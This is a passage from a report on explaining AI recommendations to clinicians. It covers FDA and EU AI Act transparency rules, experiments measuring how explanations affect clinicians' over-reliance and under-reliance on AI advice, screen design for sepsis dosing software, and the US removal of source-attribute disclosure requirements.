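Two of the FDA's examples are software that ranks drugs by their results in past clinical studies. The one for cancer drugs passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies closest to her patient, while the one for depression treatments fails because it does neither. Another product suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation. The guidance contains no test of whether a feature attribution, which might supply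 that information, is faithful. It mentions only that some developers may need to check usability.

Software for urgent decisions cannot avoid regulation as a medical device by explaining its recommendations. The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. A sepsis alert is therefore a device, and software that advises on vasopressors for a patient in septic shock almost certainly would be too. The FDA also considers how automated the software is. National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings, which leaves developers uncertain about which software the term covers.

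Software that changes a dose by itself directs treatment and gives nobody a recommendation to review, so it falls outside the exemption as well. The FDA's device rules then apply, but the agency can still authorize a model that nobody can interpret. The exemption therefore gives developers an incentive to make assistive software for non-urgent decisions explainable, but little incentive to do the same for the most autonomous systems.

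### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include most AI devices that need review by an independent assessment body, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers," such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

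The instructions must cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks, human oversight and maintenance. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs, which an investigator would need. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable," and the article does not specify a method or require a reason for every decision. The article is mostly useful to the manager choosing a product. Patients' rights to an explanation come from other provisions.

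Article 13 does not yet apply. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set two start dates for the high-risk rules:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which are mostly outside medicine (hiring and credit, for example) but include emergency patient triage.
- August 2, 2028, for AI covered by EU product safety laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that this is the date for medical devices.

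The rules don't apply to a system already on the market by its start date unless its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A private clinic could therefore buy dosing software in early 2028 and use it for years without Article 13 applying to it.

Medical devices may also be removed from the high-risk rules before those rules take effect. The Commission has proposed moving the devices to another part of the Act, and Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to them only if a later act restored those requirements. The July amendment moved machinery in this way but not medical devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on December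 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that overlap with device law and asked the Commission for rules tailored to medical AI. The committee's vote is a negotiating position, and the dates above still apply.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* makes the industry's case that device law already requires manufacturers to prove clinical validity and monitor devices after sale, so a second procedure adds work without adding safety. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replies that medical AI would still be labelled "high-risk" but lose the meaningful obligations attached to that label. The industry's complaint about duplicate assessments is reasonable, but its examples concern clinical validity and safety checks, not the information a hospital needs to interpret an output. Lawmakers could merge the assessments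 and still require that information. Until they decide, a hospital can require the information listed in Article 13 through its purchase contracts.

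## Measuring whether explanations improve clinicians' reliance on AI

Seeing the reasons for a recommended dose may help a doctor notice that the recommendation is wrong. It may also make her more likely to accept the recommendation, because advice looks better founded when it comes with reasons. Experiments can separate these two effects only if they measure the right things.

### Under-reliance and over-reliance

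Suppose an AI system gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. A clinician follows 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. *Under-reliance* is the share of correct advice she rejects, which is 8 of 80, or 10 percent. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong advice she follows, which is 12 of 20, or 60 percent. If she decides wrongly whenever she rejects correct advice and correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice, she makes 80 correct decisions, the same number as the AI system would alone.

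The developer now adds an explanation. One version merely makes the advice more convincing, while another helps her tell good advice from bad:

| | No explanation | Convincing explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, of 80 | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 20 | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% | 30% |
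| Total advice followed | 84 | 92 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 90 |

With the convincing explanation, she follows more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. She would probably report trusting the software more, but her decisions are no better. The informative explanation helps her make ten more correct decisions, although she accepts slightly less advice than before. A hospital that judged explanations by how often clinicians accept the advice would mistakenly choose the convincing one.

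Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, the convincing explanation would raise the clinician's accuracy from 87.5 to about 91 percent. If the AI were right only half the time, it would lower her accuracy from 65 to 57.5 percent. An experiment therefore needs to report accuracy separately for correct and wrong advice, which means giving participants some of each. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so its result provides no evidence about over-reliance.

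Clinicians also "follow" a lot of advice that matches what they had already decided. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) use two stricter measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is the percentage of cases in which clinicians switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the percentage in which they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100 percent. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues would score about 10 percent on the first and 86 percent on the second.

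All these measures need a known correct answer, which drug doses often don't have. Researchers can ask experts to provide one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* counts a clinician's insulin dose as agreeing with an expert panel's if it goes in the same direction and differs by no more than 20 percent. Researchers can also measure how far advice moves a dose, without judging whether the new dose is better, or invent plainly dangerous advice.

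### Dosing in intensive care

Some of the AI Clinician's developers measured how much advice changes the doses doctors prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patient cases shown on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctor saw either the case alone or the case with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that most influenced them.

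Doctors who saw the AI's doses prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 milliliters per hour from those of doctors who saw only the case. When doctors also saw an explanation, the difference was 85 milliliters per hour. For vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The advice influenced the doctors, but the explanation made no measurable difference. It is unknown whether the new doses were better.

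The explanation may have been too simple, or the advice alone may have persuaded every doctor who was open to it. Several doctors said the listed inputs made no physiological sense. That reaction is hard to interpret, because an implausible explanation may reflect a faulty model or a real pattern that doctors have not noticed.

The same research group then tested plainly dangerous advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. The supposed AI recommended safe doses for four patients and an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two. The physicians chose doses before and after seeing the advice, and said whether they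 would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The physicians would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe doses and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 percent for unsafe doses, but that figure includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose themselves.

In the earlier formula for when review is worth having, these two rates make *c* 0.83 and *f* 0.29. Suppose the software's doses are unsafe 2 percent of the time and review causes no delay. Review by these physicians would then reduce harm only if an unsafe dose did at least 17 times as much harm as a needless stop. That is plausible for such extreme doses, since a physician who stops a safe dose will usually give another reasonable one. But extreme doses are also the easiest to catch, and physicians on a busy ward would probably catch fewer of them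 than these physicians, who had no time limit.

Every physician in the simulation saw four explanations with each recommendation, so the results don't show how the physicians would have done without explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by tracking the gaze of 19 of the physicians (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 2024). If physicians use explanations to detect bad advice, they should look at them more when the advice is unsafe.

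Physicians' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. Their gaze settled on the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, and the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real. Festor and colleagues report that unsafe advice did not lead physicians to look back at the monitor or the chart. Most of them probably recognized a dangerous dose from what they already knew about the patient.

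### Explanations for wrong advice

Drug choice and diagnosis allow a more direct test, because researchers can establish beforehand which answers are wrong. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best. The clinicians decided five cases alone and twelve with a recommendation. Four of the twelve recommendations were wrong.

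Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo (a statement that the advice used the patient's diagnostic codes), with four features of the patient's history, or with experts' prescribing rules. Clinicians working alone scored 0.357 on average. With advice, they scored as follows:

| Advice | No explanation | Placebo | Patient's features | Experts' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
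| Correct | 0.394 | 0.357 | 0.397 | 0.390 |
| Wrong | 0.298 | 0.311 | 0.262 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when they received wrong advice explained by the patient's features, and this was the only score significantly below that of clinicians working alone. But it was not significantly lower than the score for wrong advice with no explanation, so the experiment does not prove that this type of explanation reduced scores. The clinicians' own choices also differed greatly from the experts', and all the patients were invented. Clinicians who saw the software's advice scored 0.356, while the software alone would have scored 0.667.

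Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a larger test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), partly because regulators had recommended explanations as a protection against model errors. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw image-based explanations.

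Participants working alone were 73.0 percent accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations thus recovered only an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with an uncertainty range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

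These explanations should have made the bias fairly easy to spot. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A faithful explanation can fail because the reader does not recognize what it reveals, so checking faithfulness, as the previous section recommended, is necessary but not enough.

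In 2024, another research team compared two ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays. Each of 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, read eight X-rays, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Some saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists had made both types of explanation by hand to imitate a good AI system. With correct advice, physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with boxes and 85.3 percent with examples. With wrong advice, they were right 23.6 percent of the time with boxes and 26.1 percent with examples, a difference that was not statistically significant.

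Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Their higher accuracy with correct advice may therefore have come from quicker agreement rather than better checking. Every group in the experiment received explanations, so it compares the two types of explanation only with each other.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a more elaborate explanation. Their software named the features that suggested melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole, and marked them on the image. The 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the software's diagnoses, and finally with diagnoses and explanations. The results below are averages, and accuracy gives equal weight to melanomas and moles:

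| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all AI diagnoses | n/a | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with wrong AI diagnoses | n/a | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the software's decisions by about 18 percent and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 percent. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. These results look much like those of the convincing explanation in the invented example, although the increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was also not significant. Every clinician went through the phases in the same order, so some of the extra trust may reflect familiarity with the software.

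The study was too small to answer the most important question, whether explanations make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. If every decision were independent, it would take roughly 1,400 wrong recommendations in each group to reliably detect a rise in over-reliance from 63 to 68 percent. Most experiments include far fewer because researchers worry that participants will stop trusting software that is often wrong. A nonsignificant difference in over-reliance is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is safe.

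Some experiments have found that explanations improve clinicians' accuracy. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1 percent with unexplained AI and 83.8 percent with explained AI. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of diseased cases, so the improvement seems to have come from fewer false alarms. In a follow-up to the melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and explanations raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over unexplained AI.

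Marking a region may help most when the clinician can check it by looking. A radiologist can see whether a marked spot resembles a lesion, but a doctor who learns that lactate contributed 0.30 to a risk score has no similar way to verify the number. Even for images, the results are mixed. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it assessed, about 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with AI and 88.5 percent with AI and a heat map. Adding the heat map did not significantly improve accuracy over AI alone.

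### Explanations from language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output as either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

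Radiologists' accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with a single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than with a list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 80 percent of the time with the list, 30.6 percent with the single diagnosis and 30.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning, so over-reliance was practically the same with reasoning as with the single diagnosis. If radiologists had been checking the reasoning, they should also have followed a correct diagnosis less often when the reasoning for it was wrong. They followed it more often, 94.0 percent of the time when the reasoning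 was wrong and 90.8 percent when it was right.

Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. The advantage of reasoning over a single diagnosis remained after statistical adjustment for whether the model was correct. It was not significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but that analysis left out many cases where the format could have made a difference.

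The poor result for the list is a more useful warning, because it shows that developers need to test a display even when it copies a good clinical habit. Doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the five listed diagnoses may have seemed complete, which would make radiologists less likely to think of a sixth.

Citations are another common safeguard. Chanda and colleagues tested them in 2026 with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

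Relative AI reliance was 64.3 percent and relative self-reliance was 64.6 percent, so the physicians were far from accepting everything. But both rates depended strongly on whether they thought at least one passage supported the model's answer:

| | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
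| Kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Apparent support was a useful guide on average, with physicians making 93 good switches and only 15 bad ones in the left-hand column. But it failed when they most needed protection, because a passage about the right disease can seem to support a wrong answer.

The experiment does not prove that the citations caused the switches. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated the passages more generously. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations or include a group without them, and the second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. A better experiment would randomly attach supportive, merely relevant and contradictory passages to both right and wrong answers.

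Other work on language models suggests the same. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which did not test clinicians, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers and made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which generated explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

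The newer trials confirm that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. The format also matters a great deal. In one trial, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often with a list as with step-by-step reasoning. Evidence about one format therefore does not reliably predict the effect of another, even when the same model produces both.

### What makes clinicians trust a system

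Many studies only ask clinicians whether explanations increase their trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased trust in four of seven imaging studies and had little or no effect in two, while one study was inconclusive.

Clinicians' reports about explanations often differ from their behavior. In the first dosing experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict how closely they followed explained advice. In the simulated ward, physicians rated explanations based on similar training cases lowest, yet they looked at them more than at any other type, relative to their size on the screen. The radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues found the three formats about equally helpful, although one of them led to far more over-reliance.

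Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful but followed them less. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning made choices that matched the recommendation only 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who said they were not familiar at all. The more familiar clinicians also had lower scores and higher confidence, so familiarity did not make them more discerning.

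Clinicians report much more trust in AI when it agrees with their own view. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues found an average trust score of 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the software's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, most trusted explanations that matched clinical reasoning. Clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* also wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking, although a few valued ones that challenged it.

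This is a reasonable way to judge a stranger, but it limits what software can contribute, because a system that always agrees with the doctor can't correct her. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* reports that explanations matter more when the AI and the clinician disagree. Developers should therefore test explanations mainly on disagreements, where a familiar-sounding reason could lead a doctor to accept a correction or to abandon a correct decision.

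Experience with a system also changes trust. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* summarizes research showing that trust falls quickly after an error and may not fully recover even if the system then performs well. A doctor who sees one bad dose recommendation in the first week may reject good ones for months. Early success can raise trust, and Festor and colleagues gave every physician a safe recommendation first to establish some. An experiment lasting an hour can't show how these effects develop over a year of use.

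Colleagues had limited influence in both experiments. In the first dosing experiment, other doctors' doses did not significantly change prescriptions and had less effect than the AI's doses. The two sets of doses differed, though, so the experiment was not a fair comparison of the two sources. In the simulated ward, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about an unsafe dose and succeeded only 5 percent of the time. Neither experiment tested the effect of a respected senior doctor recommending the software itself, which could be much larger.

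Testing a system on the hospital's own patients is a better reason for trust than any of these, because it bears directly on whether the advice will be right for those patients. Doctors in the first dosing experiment said that evidence matters, rating the importance of randomized trials at 3.33 out of 5 and of observational evidence at 3.01. But none of these experiments compared clinicians who knew their hospital had tested a system with clinicians who knew it had not, so the effect of local testing on their behavior remains unclear.

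A hospital can test the explanations it plans to use. It could take old cases, add some wrong recommendations that the software might realistically make, and randomly show its clinicians the advice with or without the explanation. If the explanation reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, the hospital has to compare the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. For vasopressors, the harm from one more accepted overdose could outweigh the benefit of many good recommendations that doctors would otherwise have rejected.

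## Designing the screen on which a clinician sees a recommendation

Once a hospital has decided what to explain, the explanation has to fit on a screen that a doctor may look at for a few seconds between patients. Most evidence on how to do this comes from small studies in which researchers interview clinicians or watch them use a prototype. These studies are good at showing why a screen fails, but they seldom measure whether a better one improves treatment.

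### When the advice appears

Correct advice doesn't help if it arrives after the clinician has made the decision. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians who had used the sepsis alert in Epic, a widely used health record software. The alert relies on vital signs and test results, many of which aren't available when a patient first arrives. One emergency physician said that following it would put her three to four hours behind. It often went off just after she had diagnosed sepsis and begun ordering treatment, but hospital policy still required a clinician to respond. She estimated that emergency physicians are already interrupted more than 20 times an hour, so the alerts were easy to tune out. All six clinicians had come to ignore them.

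Advice also has to appear where people make the decision. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* says early diagnostic programs failed partly because users had to retype a long list of information into a separate system. Yang (2019) found that doctors deciding whether to implant a mechanical heart pump almost never made that decision in front of a computer. The resulting design puts a prognosis in the corner of the slides for the team's decision meeting. It is meant to slow people down only in the few cases where the prognosis adds useful information.

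Dosing software that recalculates every four hours for 20 patients produces 120 recommendations a day. It should show them on the page where the doctor already sets doses, and interrupt only when the suggested change is large and the patient could come to harm before the doctor next opens that page.

### Whether the doctor commits first

The screen can show the recommendation immediately or ask the doctor for her own view first. Asking first makes her think about the patient before the software can influence her. It also gives the hospital a record of what she would have done alone, which it needs to work out how often the advice corrected or misled her. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that designs that force people to think can reduce overreliance on AI.

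A drawback of answering first is that people may defend their initial answer. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues seldom switched to the software's answer, even when it was correct. This is a reason to ask for only a rough initial answer, though it doesn't prove that answering first made them stubborn. For septic shock, the doctor could tap "more," "same" or "less" for each treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues offered clinicians these choices because they resemble how doctors decide at the bedside. The doctor must be able to skip this step if the patient is collapsing.

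### One option or several

Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 18,143 patients. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four real, anonymized patients while thinking aloud. For the first patient, the clinicians saw no AI advice. For the second, they saw a recommendation in text, and for the third, they also saw a chart of the inputs that had most affected how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, a different chart ranked five possible treatments by the model's score and used color to show how often doctors had chosen each. The researchers picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from what doctors usually did.

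*Concordance*, the share of cases in which the clinician and the system choose the same action, was about 42 percent whichever display the clinicians saw. Without any advice, they happened to make the model's choice 33 percent of the time. They rated the advice as more useful with the chart of inputs than as text alone, but they did not follow it more. Their spoken reasoning fell into four patterns:

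| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never affected their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They often took some parts and rejected, changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed all of it or none of it |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

One clinician, for example, agreed with giving norepinephrine but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four to appropriate reliance. That view is reasonable when there is no agreed correct dose, but without one the study can't show that negotiators treated patients better.

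Showing several options makes negotiation easier. It also reveals when the model gave several treatments similar scores, which happened often and which a single recommendation hides. But some clinicians worried that seeing what other doctors usually do would teach novices to copy common mistakes. Clinicians also rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they had the chart of options than when they had no AI. The chart always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

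Lists of diagnoses worked badly in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, but the two studies are compatible because a list of diagnoses can omit the right one, whereas several doses may all be defensible. For dosing, it seems sensible to show a second option when the scores are close, and always to let the doctor enter a different dose.

### How to express uncertainty

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. Clinicians wanted a certainty score with each prediction and suggested that the software could stay silent when the score was low.

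Such a score helps only if clinicians know what it covers. After their interviews, Zhang and colleagues built a prototype called SepsisLab, which forecasts a patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours and draws a gray band around the forecast. To calculate the band, the program fills in missing test results with many plausible values and measures how much the forecast varies. The band therefore tends to narrow as results arrive, even if the model is badly wrong about that kind of patient.

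SepsisLab decides whether to ask for more tests by calculating the entropy *e* of the predicted probability of sepsis, *p*:

e = −p log(p) − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The program measures uncertainty as the entropy *e* of a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p*. With natural logarithms, *e* peaks at about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to about 0.33 when *p* is 0.9. The program recommends tests if *e* exceeds a set threshold, so when a wrong prediction has a high probability, it may never recommend the test that would correct the error.

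Zhang and colleagues chose the gray band because earlier research found that such bands inspire trust. They acknowledged that other displays produce more accurate judgments of risk, but thought clinicians needed only a rough comparison. Accurate judgment is a better criterion than trust for a screen meant to produce appropriate reliance.

Exact doses can suggest more certainty than the model has. The AI Clinician chose among five fluid levels, and the middle one was shown as a recommendation of 75 milliliters over four hours. One clinician compared this to "sprinkling water on her." The dose was so small because the developers had set the levels by how often doctors gave each amount, and most four-hour periods in the records involved little fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest recommending a general strategy, such as fluid without vasopressors, unless the specific dose is known to affect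 survival.

### What belongs one click away

Epic's sepsis module showed the percentage each factor contributed to the score, but this explanation was so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it. Another complained that Epic already shows everything and makes it hard to find what matters, so moving everything to the front would not have helped. A useful test from Tonekaboni and colleagues is whether the information could change what the clinician does next. For example, highlighting age is pointless if doctors would treat patients of any age the same way, even if age strongly affects the prediction.

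Clinicians in the two studies seem to disagree about counterfactuals. Those in Toronto thought that seeing counterfactuals and similar past patients would overload them in intensive care, where they have little time to act. Those who tried SepsisLab liked seeing how a new lactate result might change the forecast, probably because SepsisLab attached each counterfactual to a test they could order.

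Results on old patient records support choosing laboratory tests this way. The model was scored on how well it separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6 percent of results that the program selected, and 0.90 with all of them. The evidence from clinicians is much weaker. The same six people whose complaints had shaped the prototype tried it on ten old cases for about 30 minutes, and nobody measured whether their diagnoses improved.

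Sometimes a doctor needs more information about the patient rather than about the model. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the dosing study wanted a bedside check, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. An on-screen prompt to do such a check may be more useful than another chart.

Advice from a language model needs a particularly careful layout because fluent prose can mix facts from the record with the model's inferences. A 2026 trial of citations by Chanda and colleagues suggests that links to sources are not enough. The screen could place the relevant line from the patient's record beside each claim and give equal space to the strongest evidence against the recommendation. A button labeled "What argues against this?" might also help, because explanations can discourage follow-up questions. A hospital would have to test both ideas.

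### How to record disagreement

When Epic's alert goes off, nurses must either choose a response, such as "treatments already initiated", or silence it for a short time, after which it goes off again. Because they have to respond, they may pick whichever button closes the alert fastest, so we may learn little about their clinical judgment from their responses.

Recording a recommendation only as "accepted" or "rejected" misses most of what clinicians do when they adapt it. Suppose the software suggests less fluid and more norepinephrine. If the doctor reduces the fluid, leaves the norepinephrine unchanged and plans to reassess in an hour, neither label is accurate. The log should record each drug separately, with the doses the patient actually received and any decision to wait.

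The doctor could also give an optional reason with one tap: wrong data, a bedside finding or a different judgment. If the data are wrong, the record needs correcting. If doctors repeatedly cite bedside findings, that suggests the model lacks an important input. A different judgment may not indicate a fault.

### The model facts label and US disclosure rules

Doctors should get an introduction to a product before they use it on a patient. Winter and Wilcox (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them AI predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths, its limitations and what its designers had optimized it for. They compared this to knowing a colleague's standards when asking for a second opinion. Writing such an introduction can also improve the product. Cai, Winter and colleagues, in *Onboarding Materials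 as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, report that drafting training materials for a prostate cancer assistant changed the developers' understanding of what users needed.

A *model facts label* puts this information on one page. Researchers at Duke University proposed the format in 2020, with sections on the model's purpose, performance, proper use and warnings. For the AI Clinician as its developers published it in 2018, the label would include these facts:

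- The goal is survival 90 days after admission to intensive care. There is no blood pressure target.
- The training records came from one Boston hospital.
- The developers evaluated the doses on old records, not by treating patients.
- The model has no access to a bedside examination and no memory of the patient's earlier states.

US rules have required something similar for about two years. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology certifies health record software, and providers can lose Medicare payments if they don't use certified products. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the "source attributes" that this software had to make available by the end of 2024, including a tool's developer and funding, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and its use of demographic data. The software had to give users a plain-language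 description on the screen or through a link. California Attorney General (2026), a letter defending the requirement, compares the result to a nutrition label.

The source attribute requirement is about to end. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their hospitals and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, the agency proposed to drop them. Its final rule, HTI-5, removes them along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Certified software must still collect users' feedback on evidence-based tools, but the rule doesn't require this for predictive ones.

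National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC relied on developers' accounts that clinicians rarely used the source attributes. This is a weak reason to remove them. Few doctors will read about training data while treating a patient, but the people who buy and monitor the software need that information. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected to having to vet AI tools themselves. ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule. Until then, a hospital can copy the list of source attributes into its purchase contracts. FDA requirements and nondiscrimination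 laws still apply to the tools they cover.

### A screen for the man with septic shock

The screen below is for the assistive version of the dosing software, and its numbers are invented. At two in the afternoon, the doctor opens the page where she sets the man's infusions. She taps "less" for fluid and "same" for norepinephrine, and the software then displays its suggestion:

| | Running now | Suggested until 3:00 |
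|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.08 | More: 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Fluid (milliliters per hour) | 120 | Less: 0 to 40 |

Underneath, one line of text reads "Keeping norepinephrine at 0.08 scores almost as well," and another reads "Mean pressure 61 at 1:58. Lactate 3.4 at 9:40, over 4 hours old." The screen has two buttons, "Set doses" and "Decide later." Nothing changes at the pump until the clinician enters a dose and confirms it.

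The software's recommendation about fluid matches the clinician's own judgment, so she can concentrate on norepinephrine. She might order a new lactate test before deciding on the dose, or raise it now because the patient's hands are cold, which is information the software doesn't have.

The suggestion expires after an hour because several clinicians in the dosing study would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours. The AI Clinician was trained on four-hour steps, so its developers would have to test this shorter schedule. If the patient falls outside the system's operating domain or an essential input is missing, the screen shows the reason and suggests no dose.

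| Item | Where it goes | Reason |
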